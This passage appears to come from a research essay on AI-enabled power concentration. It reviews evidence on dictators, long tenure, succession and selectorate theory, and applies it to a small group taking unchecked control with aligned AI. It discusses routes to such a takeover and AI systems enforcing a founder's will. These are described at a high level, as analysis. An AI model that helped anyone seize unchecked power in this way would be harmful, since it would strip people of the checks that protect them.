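Unlike heirs to a throne, coup leaders have shown that they will break the law and risk other people's lives to rule. Elected officials and the heads of AI companies fall between these two groups. They have won contests that reward ambition and self-confidence, but voters, journalists, investors and courts had chances to stop them, and violence would have ended most of their careers. Extreme callousness is therefore probably less common among them than among coup leaders, though nobody has measured this for the heads of AI companies.

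The pools also overlap. Ferdinand Marcos won two presidential elections in the Philippines and governed under a constitution that limited his power until he declared martial law in 1972. Thorsen puts him among the most self-interested dictators. Decent behaviour by an official or a chief executive who still faces such limits is similarly weak evidence of how they would behave without those limits.

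Much of the selection could happen at the last step, when a leader decides whether to take unchecked power. Suppose 100 leaders get the chance and 20 of them are callous. If 16 of the callous leaders take it but only 8 of the other 80 do, two thirds of the resulting rulers are callous. If the other 80 fear what a rival would do with the same power, and 40 of them take it as a result, the callous share falls to 29%. A race between companies or countries could therefore improve the average character of those who seize power, while also making a seizure more likely.

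Power could also fall to someone who never planned to take it. A company might pull far ahead of its competitors by accident, or a president might happen to be in office when the army automates. That person could gain control without doing anything terrible and would only have to refuse to give it up, so this route should select less strongly for callousness. It would still select for it somewhat, because the people most willing to share power would give up control. Thorsen describes military rulers who took over to stabilise their countries and then handed power to civilians. People like them would be missing from any group that had held on to AI-based power for decades.

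By nonplus's estimates, the two most likely routes to control are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with an AI company. In the first case, the ruler would already be an autocrat, so the poor record of autocrats applies with little adjustment. Elected leaders are better on average than autocrats, but one who took the second route would probably have to break or evade the constitution, and those willing to do so are likely to be worse than the average elected politician.

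## What long rule does to rulers

A ruler's character may change over decades in power. In 1887 the English historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If he was right, the weight (w) a ruler gives to other people's welfare should fall over a long reign, and a small group with aligned AI could rule for a very long time.

Some economists expect self-interest alone to make long-serving rulers behave better. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to lose power in three years gets 15 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it. One who expects to stay in power for thirty years gets 150 by taxing it, and other people will build more factories if he leaves this one alone.

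Both predictions could be true, since Acton's is about rulers' motives and the economists' is about how rulers treat their subjects. A ruler could grow more selfish every year and still protect property because doing so is profitable. But Acton's prediction gives people living under a long-serving ruler a reason for fear, while the economists' gives them a reason for hope.

### The records of long-serving rulers

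*Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) tested the economists' prediction with data from 1969 to 1990, using six measures of how safe property and contracts were. These included ratings that firms sell to foreign investors, and the share of money that people keep in banks rather than in cash, which tends to be low where people distrust the courts and the government. Within a given country, five of the six measures were significantly better when the autocrat had been in power longer.

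The time an autocrat has already spent in power can suggest how much longer their rule will last, because autocrats become safer with time. Between 1948 and 1982, the chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in the second and below 10% in most years after the sixth.

Clague and colleagues found a weaker link between time in office and property rights for elected leaders than for autocrats. If the link arose because good policies keep rulers in power, it should probably be stronger for elected leaders, whom voters can punish for bad policies. Among autocrats, property rights still tended to improve with years served on five of the six measures when the study controlled for each autocrat's eventual total time in office. That total is a rough stand-in for skill, since skilled autocrats might both govern well from the start and last longer.

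However, the result is mostly about the early years. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of years in power, so going from 2 years to 10 counts for nearly twice as much as going from 10 to 25. Because a logarithm always rises, their analysis could not have shown a ruler improving for a decade and then getting worse. They also left out most communist countries, which had some of the worst long-serving rulers.

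Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) found in *The Dictator Effect* that rulers get worse the longer they hold office. Using yearly data from 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009, they estimate that each extra year in office lowers annual growth by 0.13 percentage points. After twenty years, annual growth is 2.6 points lower, a loss larger than the average growth rate in their sample. Inflation also rose with time in office, and after twenty to twenty-five years a country's Polity score was about one point lower. Adding Latin America reduced the growth effect to 0.09 points per year in office. They found no effect on growth in oil-producing countries, and little sign of one in countries with a long history as states.

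Both groups of researchers explain rulers' behaviour by how long they expect to stay in power. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that an ageing dictator expects little more time in power and so starts to plunder. Clague and colleagues doubt that age matters so much, since even an 80-year-old American man can expect to live more than five years, and autocrats usually have more to fear from a coup.

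Jones and Olken's study of leaders who died in office offers another test. If long rule makes rulers worse, growth should improve more after the deaths of those who had ruled longest. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's tenure nor his age predicted how growth changed after his death, even when they allowed for differences between autocrats and democrats. This is only weak evidence against Acton, because growth is so noisy. If tenure varied as much among their 57 leaders as in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, a rough calculation suggests they would have missed an effect of 0.13 points a year about half the time.

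The most plausible reading is that autocracies become more predictable in a ruler's first years, which makes property safer, and that growth suffers if he stays for decades. But Papaioannou and van Zanden did not follow individual rulers, so their result may not mean that rulers change. Ruthless rulers may just be more likely to last. Suppose that no ruler changes, and that half of new rulers are ruthless and have a 5% chance of losing power each year, while the other half have a 15% chance. After twenty years, about 90% of those still in power would be ruthless.

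### The same ruler with fewer people to stop him

In *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, Nyrup (2020) avoided this problem by comparing each autocrat with himself at different times. He drew on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's argument that isolated people are powerless. A ruler who keeps replacing his ministers prevents them from working together long enough to combine against him.

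Nyrup collected data on the careers of more than 50,000 cabinet members between 1966 and 2016. To measure how strong the people around an autocrat were, he divided the average years that ministers had spent in government by the autocrat's years in power. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore kept much the same cabinet for most of his rule. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya purged his cabinet soon after taking power and kept replacing ministers. Nyrup also used experts' ratings of civil society, the groups that citizens organise independently of the state.

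He then looked at 276 autocrats whose countries did not depend heavily on natural resources. Growth under the same autocrat was slower when the people around him were weaker. Halving the ministers' experience relative to the autocrat's was associated with about 0.8 percentage points less growth a year. Before accounting for constraints from the people around the autocrat, Nyrup found that growth fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each year in office, close to Papaioannou and van Zanden's estimate. The effect of time in office disappeared once he included those constraints.

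This suggests that autocrats do worse over time because they get rid of the people who could correct them, but the evidence is not conclusive. Nyrup's measure of the ministers' strength includes the autocrat's years in power, so the two are hard to separate. Simpler measures, such as the share of ministers replaced each year, gave similar but weaker results. An autocrat might also purge his cabinet because he sees a crisis coming. Nyrup addresses this only partly, by comparing growth with the previous year's constraints.

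Nyrup expected constraints to help mainly by improving decisions and reassuring investors, but he found little link between constraints and investment. Bad decisions may therefore be the more important problem. His main example is Mao. The China scholar Frederick Teiwes divides Mao's rule at 1958, because Mao took account of interests within the system until then and overrode them afterwards. In one campaign, Mao had sparrows killed because they eat grain. But sparrows also eat insects, and once they were nearly gone, locusts multiplied and made the famine worse.

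A ruler could also treat people worse as he consolidates power without making any mistakes or becoming a worse person. In the model that Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, set out, a new leader doesn't know which supporters he can trust. In each period he has a probability q of finding out that an untrustworthy supporter is untrustworthy, and he replaces those he finds. If a share a of his supporters were trustworthy at the start, the chance that a given supporter loses his place after t periods is

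q(1 − a)(1 − q)ᵗ ÷ [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ᵗ]

With a = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this falls from 10% at the start to about 2% after ten periods. Supporters who are confident of keeping their places have more to lose if the leader falls, so he can keep their loyalty while spending less. He provides fewer public goods and freedoms, and a larger share of his spending goes on private favours, such as opportunities for corruption. Melnick and colleagues report that real leaders, including elected ones, follow this pattern, although it matters less than how many supporters a leader needs.

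### Fear, bad news and mediocre aides

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him. A minister who reports that a policy has failed may lose his job or worse, especially if the policy was the ruler's idea. So ministers report success, and the ruler, who knows why they do it, can't trust good news even when it is true. He also can't tell who is loyal, because his secret enemies praise him as warmly as his friends do. If he responds with more repression, people tell him even less. If he tries to buy loyalty instead, he has to pay a lot of people because he can't tell who would have been loyal without the money.

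Many dictators start out leading a team that staged a coup or won a disputed election. Papaioannou and van Zanden think such a ruler comes to distrust his colleagues over time and replaces the independent ones with relatives and others who tell him what he wants to hear, which makes his economic decisions worse.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) why a rational ruler may choose mediocre aides. A competent aide is better at judging which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain by joining one. An incompetent aide can't judge this, so betrayal is riskier for him. The weaker a ruler's position, the more competence he should be willing to give up for loyalty.

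The German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 shows how much damage these problems can do. In the purges of 1937 and 1938, Stalin killed three of his five marshals. The two he spared, Kliment Voroshilov and Semyon Budyonny, were old comrades from the civil war and not very good generals. Filipp Golikov, who ran military intelligence in early 1941, knew that Stalin had shot several of his predecessors. In March he sent Stalin a report that included a fairly accurate outline of the German plan, but he concluded, as Stalin already believed, that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation. Germany invaded on 22 June and had captured around three million Soviet soldiers by the end of the year.

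Fear was only part of the cause. Stalin thought Hitler would not attack before he had finished with Britain, and several earlier warnings had included dates on which no attack came. Stalin also dismissed other agents who warned him bluntly, so better information might not have been enough. After the first disasters, he promoted abler generals and gradually listened to them more. This fits Egorov and Sonin's account, since by then he had more to fear from the German army than from his own officers.

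### Does power change people?

None of this evidence tests Acton's claim that power makes people care less about others. *The dictator effect*, the published version of Papaioannou and van Zanden's study (2014), adds a "winner effect" on dictators' personalities to its explanation of why long rule is bad for growth. But growth would also fall if the ruler's personality stayed the same and his advisers stopped telling him the truth, so growth figures can't show that his personality changed.

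Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tried to test the effect of power directly in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some people leaders and let them divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that paid them more but left less for the group in total. In an experiment with 478 people, the researchers varied how many followers leaders had and how much choice they had over the payments. Having more followers or more choice made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

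Another experiment with 240 people followed leaders as they made repeated decisions in a game. Those who had scored higher on honesty beforehand behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them as the game went on. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

This is about as close as a laboratory can get to testing Acton's claim, but unlike rulers of a country, the leaders controlled small sums and held power only for the length of an experiment. More power also gave them more opportunities to profit from selfishness, so they may have been responding to temptation without changing much as people.

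Other psychologists think that power mostly reveals the character people already have. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues measured participants' moral identity, meaning how important being moral was to their sense of themselves. They asked some participants to write about a time when they had power and others to write about an ordinary day. Everyone then decided how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one took about 5.5. If this is right, power would make rulers with a strong moral identity behave better.

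But writing about power is very different from having it, and experiments that rely on such prompts have replicated poorly. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had recalled having power were worse at taking someone else's perspective. When asked to draw an E on their own foreheads, these people more often drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 groups of participants and found essentially no effect. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people and also failed to replicate an even better-known claim, that standing in an expansive pose raises testosterone and makes people take more risks.

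These failures don't directly undermine Bendahan and colleagues, who gave people real control over money, but they make it risky to rely on the testosterone result or on DeCelles and colleagues' finding without large replications. For now, there is decent evidence that people take more for themselves when they can, but only weak evidence about whether power changes what they want.

Age can make rulers tired, rigid or forgetful without making them crueller, as it did with Leonid Brezhnev in his last years in power. Jones and Olken found no evidence that this does much harm to economic growth, but their test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

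### What aligned AI would and would not remove

Several of these problems come from a ruler's circumstances, so AI could remove them. The trade-off between loyalty and competence would mostly disappear, because an aligned system can be very capable and still be loyal. A ruler would also no longer depend on frightened officials to tell him about the harvest, provided he wanted honest answers from his AI. And if nobody could remove a ruler, gentle rulers would last as long as ruthless ones, so long-serving rulers would no longer tend to be the most ruthless.

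A small group that could override everyone else would have no independent ministers or civil society left to weaken, so its rule might not get worse through consolidation in the way that Nyrup describes. This is less comforting, because the group would start with the unchecked power that other autocrats gain over time. Before 1958, Mao was more careful because he still had to take account of other people. A ruler with decisive AI might never go through such a period.

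The benefit of a long horizon also depends on whether the ruler needs what other people produce. The autocrats whom Clague and colleagues studied had a reason to protect property because they lived off other people's output. A ruler whose machines produced everything he wanted might have no selfish reason to respect other people's property, even if he expected to rule for a thousand years.

Replacing a ruler's soldiers and officials would not prevent his character from changing or stop him ageing, although better medicine might slow the ageing. Any change in character would also matter more once dependence (d) no longer set a minimum on what he gave. In the simple model with d at zero, a fall in w from 0.40 to 0.10 over a long reign would cut everyone else's share from 29% to 9%. An experiment lasting an afternoon can't show whether fifty years of power would change a ruler that much.

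## What happens when rulers are replaced

Even a ruler whose character never changed would eventually die and be replaced. Succession threatens stability because people may fight over who comes next, and it threatens benevolence because a kind ruler can have a callous heir. Historians can count coups and civil wars, so the evidence on stability is much better than the evidence on benevolence, which they can't measure.

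### The crown-prince problem

Peter the Great of Russia accused his eldest son, Alexei, of plotting against him, and Alexei died in prison in 1718 after interrogators tortured him. In 1722 Peter decreed that a tsar could name anyone as his heir. Three years later he died without naming one, and over the next few decades the palace guards repeatedly helped decide who ruled.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain why autocrats struggle to arrange their succession. A ruler's generals and ministers stay loyal partly because they expect him to keep rewarding them. If he has no heir, the rewards may end when he dies, and whoever wins the struggle that follows may kill the losers. As he ages, each general or minister has more reason to try to seize power before the others do. Naming an heir reassures them, but the heir then gains more than anyone from the ruler's death,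 and his position helps him gather allies. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem.

The economist Gordon Tullock thought the best way to handle succession was primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. A son can wait because he can expect to outlive his father by decades, but a brother of about the ruler's age can't expect that. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee 2007) gives examples of relatives who didn't wait. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother in 1983, and the president of Equatorial Guinea took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle.

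In *Last Step to the Throne*'s model, conflict between a ruler and his heir is most likely in the middle of their relationship. The heir keeps a low profile while he gathers power, and the ruler tolerates him less and less. But a ruler close to death has little to gain from replacing his heir.

### Kings and their eldest sons

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states used primogeniture. In others, nobles elected the king, usually from the royal family, or the throne passed to the king's next brother before any of his sons.

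| Succession rule | Monarchs overthrown or killed by rivals at home | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Brother inherits | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that a monarch's risk of being overthrown at any given time was 63% lower under primogeniture than under election, after controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The reduction was about as large when they compared each state only with itself at other times. Monarchs were most likely to be overthrown where brothers inherited, which suggests that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one his own age.

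These figures may exaggerate the benefit of primogeniture. A king strong enough to impose it might have been safe anyway. Kokkonen and Sundell also count a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch lasted a year, so a king who proclaimed primogeniture but lost his throne before his son could inherit doesn't count against it. Still, these problems would have to be severe to explain a gap this large.

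Succession was dangerous for everyone else too. In a later study, quoted in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), Kokkonen and Sundell looked at monarchs who died naturally, much as Jones and Olken had done with modern leaders. They found that civil war became substantially more likely after these deaths, but the increase was smaller under primogeniture.

Primogeniture settles who rules next only if there is a son. Acharya and Lee (2019), in *Path Dependence in European Development*, found that European regions whose medieval rulers were more likely to lack male heirs are poorer today. They think disputed successions led to wars, which destroyed early state institutions. For example, Naples was richer than Paris in the early Middle Ages, but it went through a series of succession wars while a single dynasty ruled Paris for more than three centuries.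 Having many illegitimate sons, who could not inherit, did not predict later prosperity, so the pattern is probably not due to fertile kings happening to rule promising places. The link to today's incomes is much less certain than the link to medieval wars, because a lot else happened to these regions over more than five hundred years.

### Regimes without a custom to follow

A small group that took power using aligned AI would have no traditional line of succession. In *Fireside Friday* (2021), the historian Bret Devereaux compares kings with the tyrants of ancient Greece, who seized power and held it through cronies and intimidation. Nearly all the tyrants wanted to found dynasties, but he can't think of a tyranny that lasted more than three generations. He estimates that a tyranny had about an even chance of collapsing at each succession, compared with well under 10% for a monarchy. Part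 of this difference arises because people tend to call a tyranny a monarchy if it lasts long enough, but the comparison still suggests that the first few successions are the riskiest.

Modern dictators have tried to found dynasties too. Brownlee studied 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs, and found 22 cases where a son might have succeeded his father. In seven cases, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of those rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen, the party was older than the ruler, and only three sons succeeded their fathers. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Brownlee argues that an established party gives the elite another way to agree on a leader, and that without one they prefer the son to an open struggle for power.

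Written succession rules can also help. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) argues that a good succession rule must protect the current ruler from coups while giving his successor enough power to take over, and that constitutional rules can do both. *Countering Coups* similarly finds that formal succession rules protect dictators, because ambitious people who expect a turn later have less reason to plot now. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* contrasts Guinea with Tanzania, where the ruling party had by then managed four peaceful changes of leader. Guinea also began independence with a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections, but the army seized power about a week after its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in 1984.

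If these patterns carry over, a company founder or president who took power with AI would probably want to hand that power to a child or a favourite, since no older institution would stand in the way. But if AI had replaced the elite, their consent would matter less.

### How quickly a good founder's influence fades

A peaceful succession can still produce a bad ruler. Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius, who ruled Rome in turn from AD 98 to 180, had each become heir by adoption. Historians have usually ranked them among Rome's best emperors. The emperors who adopted them had no living sons, but Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his son Commodus, who was 18. Commodus killed many senators and performed as a gladiator. Conspirators had him strangled in 192, and a civil war followed.

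One bad son is weak evidence, and much of what we know about Commodus comes from senators, who hated him. But we should expect successors to an exceptional ruler to be worse on average, even if nobody chooses badly. This is regression to the mean, which is also why very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but shorter than they are.

Suppose rulers' benevolence, meaning how much they care about others, follows a bell curve. Measure each ruler's benevolence, q, in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between one ruler and the next. Then

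q of the successor = r · (q of the current ruler) + √(1 − r²) · luck

where luck is a random draw from the same bell curve. If the founder is at 2, better than about 98% of rulers, and r is 0.5, the expected benevolence of the next three rulers is 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The chance that each of them is worse than average is about 12%, 30% and 40%.

| Correlation (r) | Expected benevolence of first, second and third successor | Chance that each is below average |
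|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.08, 0.02 | 34%, 47%, 49% |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 12%, 30%, 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.60, 1.28, 1.02 | 0.4%, 5%, 12% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the founder's kindness has almost vanished by the second successor. With 0.8, it is still considerable after the third.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of r for rulers. Frederick Adams Woods, whose grades of monarchs Ottinger and Voigtländer used, tried to show that character runs in royal families. According to McCann and Fiorito's *An "American Galton"* (2025), he graded 832 royals from 1 to 10 for intellect and for morals, and concluded that inheritance accounts for more than half of a person's morality. He admitted that badly behaved families also raised their children among bad examples at court. That matters little here, since a prince who takes after a cruel father is just as cruel whether the cause is genes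 or upbringing. The bigger problem is that Woods was a eugenicist who was trying to prove that heredity mattered most, and he graded the relatives himself.

Studies of ordinary families typically find a correlation between parents and children of around 0.4 for intelligence, but only 0.1 to 0.2 for personality traits such as agreeableness. If benevolence is passed on as weakly as these personality traits, a hereditary dynasty would lose a good founder's character very quickly.

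A ruler who chooses an heir who shares their beliefs might get a closer match. But rulers who fear their heirs have a reason to pick weak ones, just as they do with ministers, so the successor could be less able than regression to the mean alone would suggest. The correlation between rulers and their successors can't be very close to 1 for the traits that affect economic growth, since Jones and Olken found that growth changed when leaders died.

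### What AI would change about succession

AI might improve medicine so much that a ruler could live for centuries. Primogeniture made kings safer because their sons expected to outlive them. An ageless ruler's heir might wait forever, so he would have a much stronger motive to overthrow the ruler. But he might have no way to do it if every armed robot obeyed only the ruler. *Last Step to the Throne* presents a model in which rulers tolerate a powerful heir near the end of their lives. An ageless ruler would never reach that stage, so he might never let anyone become a serious heir.

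It would be dangerous for an ageless ruler to name no successor, because he could still die in an accident. His AI systems might then have no clear operator, and a few lieutenants who each controlled some of them could fight over the rest.

A ruler could avoid this by telling the AI whom to obey after his death and ordering it to keep the name secret. The Yongzheng Emperor of China did something similar in 1723 by putting the name of his chosen son in a sealed box behind a plaque in the palace. Everyone knew that there was an heir, so they had less reason to prepare for a struggle, but no prince could be sure that he would gain from the emperor's death. The chosen son succeeded him peacefully in 1735. Yongzheng had to trust people to open the box and honour the name inside. Aligned AI could do this more reliably, and the ruler could also order it to disinherit anyone who had helped to kill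 him. So AI might largely solve the crown-prince problem, but it wouldn't prevent a cruel heir from taking power.

AI could also help a ruler choose an heir. According to *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, Chinese emperors had about seven sons on average, and only 45% of those who passed power down within the family were succeeded by their first-born. Chinese emperors stayed in power about as long as European monarchs, so letting a ruler choose among his sons doesn't necessarily make him less secure.

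In the example above, the founder is at 2 and r is 0.5, so a son picked at random would be at 1 on average. If the founder had seven sons by different mothers and could tell perfectly which was the most benevolent, that son would be at about 2.2 on average, slightly above the founder. If the founder's judgement correlated at only 0.3 with the truth, the chosen son would be at about 1.35. AI could judge candidates better by watching them for years, or by giving them what they believed was real power and seeing what they did with it. It could also look for candidates far beyond the ruler's family.

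But a candidate who suspected he was being tested would behave well until he was in charge. The AI would also look for whatever traits the ruler specified, so a ruler who valued obedience or revenge could use the same tests to find an heir who shared his faults. That would raise r without making rulers any kinder.

### AI as the executor of a founder's will

A founder might not need an heir if, as 80,000 Hours suggests, AI systems kept enforcing his values after he died. Leaders can already influence events after giving up power. *In the Shadows of Great Men* treats retired leaders as an informal check on their successors in some autocracies. Deng Xiaoping, for example, had given up his last senior party post when he toured southern China in 1992 and revived the country's market reforms. But Deng's influence depended on people who respected him or owed him their careers, and he died in 1997.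 An obedient AI that controlled the army and the treasury could keep enforcing a founder's values without such support.

Charitable trusts show what can go wrong even when the founder means well. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to the city, much of it to create a boarding school for poor, white, fatherless boys. The gift was generous for its time and educated thousands of children. But the school excluded black children until 1968, when it admitted them after a legal fight of more than a decade. If an AI had been carrying out Girard's will and no court could overrule it, the school might still be excluding them.

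It may also be hard to decide what a founder wanted once he is dead. Aligned AI can no longer ask him what he meant, and has only his instructions and what it knows about him. Suppose a founder orders that everyone must receive twice the average income of his own day. This might seem generous when he gives the order and miserly three hundred years later. The AI could keep paying the same amount, or it could predict what he would have said if he had lived to see how rich the world became. The difference between the two payments would grow over time, and nobody would have the authority to choose between them unless the founder had given it to someone.

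If he gives his heirs that authority, they could drop the parts of his will that they dislike, and his influence would fade much as it does now. If he gives it to nobody, r is in effect 1 for everything the instructions cover. Unless something dislodged the regime, it would stay at the founder's level, whether that was 2 or −2, and a founder at −2 could no longer change course.

### Fewer successions

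Very long lives and binding wills both make real transfers of power rarer, which is good if the founder was exceptionally kind and terrible if he was exceptionally cruel. If the correlation (r) between a ruler's kindness and his successor's is 0.5, a ruler two standard deviations kinder than average has an 88% chance of being followed by someone less kind. A ruler equally far below average has the same chance of being followed by someone kinder. Some of the worst reigns in history, including Stalin's and Mao's, ended only when the ruler died.

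If a founder with a benevolence of 2 rules for four generations, average benevolence over that period is 2. If he rules for only one and three successors rule for the rest, the average is about 0.9. For a founder at −2, the averages are −2 and about −0.9. For a founder drawn at random, a longer reign doesn't change the expected average but makes both extremes more likely.

However, founders are probably not a random draw, since people who seize power may well be more callous than people who inherit it. If founders average −1 on a scale where heirs would eventually settle at 0, four generations under a founder would average −1, while four generations under a founder and three successors would average about −0.5. On these assumptions, normal succession would be better for everyone else, even though it would end the rule of the occasional excellent founder. The historical evidence gives this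 only limited support, because growth did not rise on average after autocrats died.

Successions would also become more dangerous if any ruler could make himself permanent. Suppose each new ruler has a 2% chance of being a tyrant who makes himself permanent, while all the others eventually die or step down. After fifty successions, the chance that a tyrant has taken over permanently is about 64%. Testing heirs could lower each ruler's 2% chance. A kind founder could also order the AI systems to stop any later ruler from making himself permanent, but the systems would have to refuse a direct order from the person in charge.

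## How needing supporters shapes what rulers do

The simple model of a ruler's generosity used one number, d (for dependence), to represent everything that forces him to treat people well. The economist Mancur Olson's theory traces d to a ruler's need for what his subjects produce, while selectorate theory traces it to his need for supporters. AI could remove either need without removing the other, so it matters which one has made rulers treat people well.

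### The bandit who settles down

Olson read about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and so would fix its problems, as the owner of a house fixes faulty wiring. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) examines how far this is true.

The warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yuxiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. Olson argues that this is because a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, knowing the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, so people produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take part of every harvest, and he collects more in the long run if people know they will keep the rest. He also gains from roads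 and courts that make them more productive, and he has a reason to stop anyone from killing them, since they pay his taxes. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

Suppose the ruler takes a share t of national income. If spending one more unit on public goods raises national income by x, he gets tx back, so he keeps spending until tx = 1, when the last unit raises national income by 1/t. If t is 0.5, he stops when the last unit raises national income by two. He won't build a bridge that would raise it by 1.5 for every unit spent, even though the country would be richer, because he would get back only 0.75 per unit.

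He also chooses t. A higher tax rate brings in more money until people cut back so much on work and investment that revenue starts to fall, and a selfish ruler goes right up to that point. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, write the two choices as one problem. The ruler picks the tax rate t and the spending on public goods G that maximise

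t · Y(t, G) − G

where Y is national income, which rises with G and falls with t.

For example, in an invented economy where Y = 80(1 − t)√G, the ruler's best tax rate is 50%, and he spends 100 on public goods. The table compares this with a government that taxes people only to pay for public goods and chooses the tax rate and spending that leave them as well off as possible.

| Who governs | Tax rate | Spending on public goods | National income | What people keep |
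|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A selfish ruler | 50% | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| A government that serves everyone | 25% | 225 | 900 | 675 |

People are much better off under the selfish ruler than under anarchy, but they keep less than a third of what they could have had. The villager was right that a king would fix problems in his country, but overlooked that the king would also take as much from his people as he could.

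A ruling majority would take less than an autocrat, because its members also earn wages and profits, which high taxes reduce. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), McGuire and Olson prove that even an entirely selfish majority, if it had a large enough share of the country's earnings, would redistribute nothing to itself and would treat the minority as well as its own members.

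An autocrat's subjects can't easily make up for the public goods he fails to provide. Azfar and McGuire find that if he let a province tax itself to pay for more of them, even a perfectly democratic one would choose not to. In their invented economy, an extra local tax of 1% raises about 4. Spending it adds 8 to national income, and people keep half of that. But they have paid the 4 in tax, and the higher rate discourages enough work to cost them another 4, so they end up 4 worse off. A small group that taxed people this heavily could allow local democracy without making them any richer.

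In Azfar and McGuire's model, public goods matter only because they raise output, so a selfish ruler would vaccinate workers but have no reason to look after people who will never work again.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objects that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Stalin's grain seizures in the early 1930s helped to kill millions of peasants whom he could have taxed for decades. Olson knew that rulers want armies and prestige more than palaces, but a ruler who only wanted money for tanks would still have kept those peasants alive. Olson's theory therefore fits greedy rulers better than fanatical ones, and Thorsen's obituaries suggest that many dictators were not mainly greedy.

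### Paying ten people or a thousand

Olson's ruler also never has to spend anything to stay in power, an assumption that *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) makes explicit in a later version of the model. Real rulers worry about losing power, and rebels can use the same roads that carry grain. In one story, the president of Rwanda asked Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire for help against an invasion. Mobutu replied that he had ruled for decades without building a road, whereas the president had built roads and his enemies were now driving down them.

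Selectorate theory is about what rulers do to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. The winning coalition, of size W, is the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who could in principle join that coalition. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so S was in the millions, but he relied on the Republican Guard and his own clan, so W was small. In a two-party democracy, W is closer to half the voters.

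Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100, which he can either divide among his supporters or spend on clean water worth 1 to each person in the country. If he needs 10 supporters, each would get 10 and much prefer the money, but if he needs 1,000, each would get only 0.1 and prefer the water. Supporters prefer the water once there are more than 100 of them, because each share of the money is then worth less than 1.

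In a country of 10,000 people, the water from a waterworks is worth 10,000 in total. A ruler with ten supporters gives that up to hand out 100 among them. He may be fond of his people, but if he builds the waterworks, a rival can replace him by offering the money to those ten supporters.

How much a ruler must give his supporters depends on how easily he could replace them. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* explains that supporters in a large selectorate (the pool of people from which rulers draw supporters) have more reason to fear that the next ruler would leave them out, so the current ruler can do less for them and still stay in power.

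A simplified version of the theory shows how large this effect could be. A challenger offers the ruler's supporters the whole budget for one year if they change sides. After that he chooses his own coalition, and each of them has a chance of W/S of being in it. Suppose they value money a year from now at δ times its value today. To keep them loyal, the ruler must pay them a yearly total of

budget × (1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δW/S)

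With a budget of 100, ten supporters and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a ruler pays his supporters a total of about 10 if the selectorate, the group from which supporters are drawn, has 1,000 members, 18 if it has 20, and 55 if it has 11. He keeps the rest. Because a larger selectorate lets him pay less, this may be one reason dictators hold elections in which everyone votes and only one side can win. These elections don't threaten the ruler, and his supporters can see from them how many people could take their places.

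Leopold II ruled two countries at once and depended on different supporters in each. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch whose ministers needed a majority in parliament, and all adult men gained the vote in 1893. During his reign the country restricted child labour and grew richer. In the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, he depended mainly on the Force Publique, an army of African soldiers under European officers. It forced villagers to collect wild rubber, taking hostages and killing those who collected too little, and the population may have fallen by millions.

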